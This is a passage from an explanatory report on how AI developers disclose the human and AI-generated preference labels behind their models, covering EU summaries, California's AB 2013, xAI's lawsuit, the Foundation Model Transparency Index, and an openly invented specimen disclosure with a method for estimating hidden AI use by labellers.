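| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5, xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark, Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. The best grades mostly went to small or public-minded projects that release their models openly. Chinese companies' grades varied. MiniMax's M3 and Tencent's Hy3 received the same grades as Gemini 3 Pro, well above DeepSeek-V4's.

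These grades are only a rough guide to what companies disclose about human and AI labels. Of the method's 242 metrics, 28 concern synthetic and other data, compared with 46 for crawled websites, which matter more to copyright holders. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data, so they can judge whether a summary is plausible and consistent but not whether it is true.

The Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this analysis preliminary, and the number may be too high, since one of the 46 appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google's family summary names. Still, a summary that researchers can't find is a real problem, because the Act requires providers to publish it where people would find the model. Euractiv, cited by the Lab, reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. Providers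 that break the rules risk fines.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), by the researchers behind the assessment, argues that privacy watchdogs can't tell whether a model learned from sensitive data and that researchers still struggle to understand what went into it. It considers the summaries the best available chance to learn what leading models train on, despite significant flaws in the form.

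### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the twelve topics the summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The twelfth is whether the developer "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation". A developer can answer yes without disclosing how much synthetic data it used or what the data was for.

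OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It repeats the phrase about "human trainers and researchers", followed by one sentence on AI: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." OpenAI reports that its datasets contain trillions of tokens and that it has been collecting data since about 2018.

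The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that Anthropic's version is longer and more structured. It expects other developers to base their summaries on these two, since many seemed to be waiting for the leading companies to go first. If so, vague early summaries could set a low standard for the industry.

Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic's summary fails to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic lists four types of data, including human preference data, so it does acknowledge using human judgments. But Johnston finds little else in the summary that the public didn't already know:

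- For the number of data points, Anthropic gives "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers too low by a factor of at least 10,000.
- For when it collected public data, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model, gives no collection period.
- Neither document gives the dates when Anthropic first used its datasets.
- Asked about aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answers that its datasets may include it if their sources do, which is true of any dataset.

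These points are easy to check against the twelve topics, and they are stronger than the accusation in the title. Johnston ran the summary through an AI detector called Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-written. The PDF's title also still contained the word "DRAFT". Johnston concludes that there is about a 99.99% chance that AI wrote the summary, because Pangram reportedly flags only 1 in 10,000 human texts. The probability also depends on how common AI-written summaries are, but the conclusion is plausible. Whether AI wrote the summary matters less than whether it is accurate, because models and people can both write precise or vague disclosures.

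Johnston's article includes no reply from Anthropic. It describes the company's summary as possibly the best among its peers, and those of OpenAI and xAI as similarly vague.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is suing to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. In court papers quoted by SoylentNews, it claims that its dataset sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are all secret, and that disclosing them could reduce their value "to zero". Its example is that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire an important dataset if it discovered that xAI was using it.

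On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* says he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its datasets too "generalized" and "abstract". xAI can try again with better evidence. On free speech, Bernal reasoned that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between products. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it.

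xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime, but it has no penalties of its own. California's attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition.

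The outcome could affect more than California. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj describes the law as modest but expects xAI's constitutional arguments to reappear in challenges to other transparency laws. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, make the same point about laws in New York and Illinois and any future federal rules. They aren't neutral, as their organisation filed a brief against xAI. They compare the summary California requires to an ingredient label, but those labels list the main ingredients in order of quantity, which the law doesn't require.

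Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which weakens xAI's claim that compliance would be ruinous. These summaries reveal very little, though, so they show that companies can safely publish a vague summary but are much weaker evidence that they can safely publish a detailed one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure in more detail than either law. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator met. IBM scored 95. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36, and a bottom group that included xAI averaged 15. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

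Five indicators bear directly on human and AI data. Anthropic met none of them and Google met two.

| Indicator | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of new human data | 0: internal teams and unnamed vendors | 0: withheld for safety and security |
| Instructions given to those sources | 0: only older published guidelines | 0: only a general commitment to provide instructions |
| Workers' pay, location and protections | 0: protections but no pay | 0: general principles only |
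| Models that generated synthetic data | 0: withheld as proprietary | 1: Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2 models |
| Purpose of the synthetic data | 0: withheld as proprietary | 1: safety examples, prompts and responses |

Some of these zeros went to companies that had disclosed relevant information. Anthropic has published detailed labelling instructions in its research, but Stanford CRFM gave no point because it was unclear whether Anthropic still uses them. CRFM also acknowledged that Anthropic provides significant information on workers' protections. Google cites guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, which includes paying workers above the local living wage, but it doesn't report what the people who worked on Gemini earned. To get the point on workers' pay and protections, a company would have to disclose the pay, the protections and any country where at least a quarter of the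 workers live. It could also get the point by disclosing that it doesn't know.

Google's answer about synthetic data is unusually informative. Google says it has models interact with one another to produce some of the prompts for reward models and reinforcement learning, then has AI generate a representative sample of responses to train its reward models. But it doesn't say whether people or AI choose between the responses. A company can therefore meet both indicators on synthetic data without disclosing the proportion of human to AI preference labels.

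The scores are also a year old. Google now names a newer family of models as a source of synthetic data in its EU summary, and OpenAI names three models in its own. A high score in the Index doesn't guarantee good disclosure elsewhere. IBM scored 95 points, but the AI Accountability Lab couldn't find EU summaries for several of IBM's recent Granite models.

### What the three largest developers reveal about labels

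Across these documents, each company is more open about one aspect and less about another.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Fable 5.1 card, policy on training data | GPT-6 Astra card and EU summary, Californian summary | Gemini 3 EU summary, answers to the Index |
| Prompts | Some from users who opted in or sent feedback | Some from users | Some from users, some AI-written |
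| Human judgments | "Preference selection" and ratings by people | "Human trainers", with no mention of judging | "Human-preference data" |
| AI judgments | Constitutional AI | Not mentioned | "Critic feedback" |
| Models behind the synthetic data | "Other models" | Three named, others unnamed | Gemini families named, others unnamed |
| Human share of labels | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Undisclosed AI use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

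The row on AI judgments needs some care because Anthropic's policy first describes post-training as human reviewers evaluating the model's responses, and mentions Constitutional AI only in a later section. Someone who read only the first description would reasonably think that people made all the judgments.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Companies give two main reasons for withholding this information. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that it wanted to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google cited security, arguing that detailed information about training data gives attackers "a roadmap" to reconstruct or manipulate it.

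Both reasons are fairly convincing for some details. A competitor that knew which vendor employed a company's best legal experts could try to hire them. Companies evidently take such risks seriously, since Google reportedly left Scale AI over a similar concern after Meta invested in it. An attacker who knew the vendor could apply for a job there and submit harmful labels. And if a developer published the test pairs it uses to catch undisclosed AI use, labellers could learn to recognise them.

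The same reasons for secrecy are much weaker for totals and proportions. xAI fears that rivals will buy the datasets it uses, but a rival can't simply buy comparisons that a company commissioned for its own models. The comparisons would also be less useful to the rival because they compare another model's responses. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that people made, say, 30% of the safety labels. A competitor might learn something about the company's budget, but rounded figures would limit this. Meta and NVIDIA have published counts of human comparisons, though for open models, where they had less reason to keep their methods secret.

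Ordinary users probably wouldn't read such figures, but others could use them. A hospital choosing an assistant could find out whether doctors or an AI judge assessed the medical answers the assistant learned from. A company that uses one assistant to train or judge another could estimate whose preferences it is passing on. Researchers could see whether an assistant that flatters people more had learned from more user ratings or more AI labels.

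Disclosing the mix as a single percentage could mislead people. California's law only requires developers to disclose whether they used any synthetic data, although SoylentNews reports that the summaries would help consumers assess how much a model used, and that this could serve as a measure of quality. Even an exact share would be a poor measure, since AI labels trained models about as well as human labels in Google's summarization experiments. Customers who assumed that human labels were always better might avoid a good model, and developers would then have a reason to describe AI-assisted work as human.

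On balance, companies have a reasonable case for keeping their vendors, detailed instructions and detection methods secret, but not for withholding the number of human and AI labels in each broad area. They probably have most of these numbers already, since they pay for the human labels and generate the AI ones themselves.

### A specimen disclosure

The following table shows what a developer could publish without naming a vendor. All the numbers are invented.

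| | Conversation | Specialist work | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 200,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Prompts | 140,000 from users, 60,000 from labellers | 30,000 from professionals, 10,000 AI-written | 40,000 from labellers, 120,000 AI-written |
| Responses | All from the model in training | All from the model in training, except 8,000 that professionals edited | All from the model in training |
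| Labels | 60,000 human, 140,000 AI | 40,000 human | 20,000 human, 140,000 AI |
| AI judge | Previous version of the model | None | Previous version of the model, following published principles |
| AI help the developer provided | None | Critique shown after the labeller's first choice | None |
| Human labels removed for undisclosed AI use | 1,500 | 300 | 700 |

The counts in the other rows exclude the 2,500 labels that the developer removed. For the 400,000 comparisons, AI wrote about a third of the prompts, made 70% of the labels, and wrote 99% of the 800,000 responses without human editing. People judged all the specialist work but only an eighth of the safety comparisons, a difference that would not be visible from the overall figure of 70%. The developer would list the reward model's scores separately. It could add the workers' pay and main countries, which are among the Index's criteria.

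Removed labels show only the AI use that the developer caught. To estimate the rest, it could have a random sample of labellers judge similar pairs under supervision, without access to a chatbot. It would then compare how often supervised and unsupervised labels match the choices of a popular chatbot. If $s$ is the match rate under supervision, $u$ the rate without it and $c$ the rate at which two runs of the chatbot match, the estimated share of secret AI labels is

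$$\frac{u - s}{c - s}$$

Suppose supervised labels match the chatbot's 68% of the time, unsupervised labels match them 70.7% of the time, and two runs of the chatbot match each other 95% of the time. The estimated share of unsupervised labels that came from an AI tool is the 2.7-point difference between the first two rates divided by the 27-point difference between 68% and 95%, or 10%. With 5,000 supervised judgments, sampling error alone gives a range of about 5% to 15%. The developer would report that between 6,000 and 18,000 of its 120,000 human labels probably came from an AI tool, so people made about 27% of all labels instead of 30%.

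This estimate assumes that labellers choose the same way whether or not they are supervised. If supervision makes them more careful, their match rate with the chatbot could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to cheating. Labellers may also use chatbots that disagree with the one in the test, which would make the estimate too low. The developer should therefore publish its method along with the range. An outside auditor with access to the labels could check both, while vendor names and the test pairs could stay secret.
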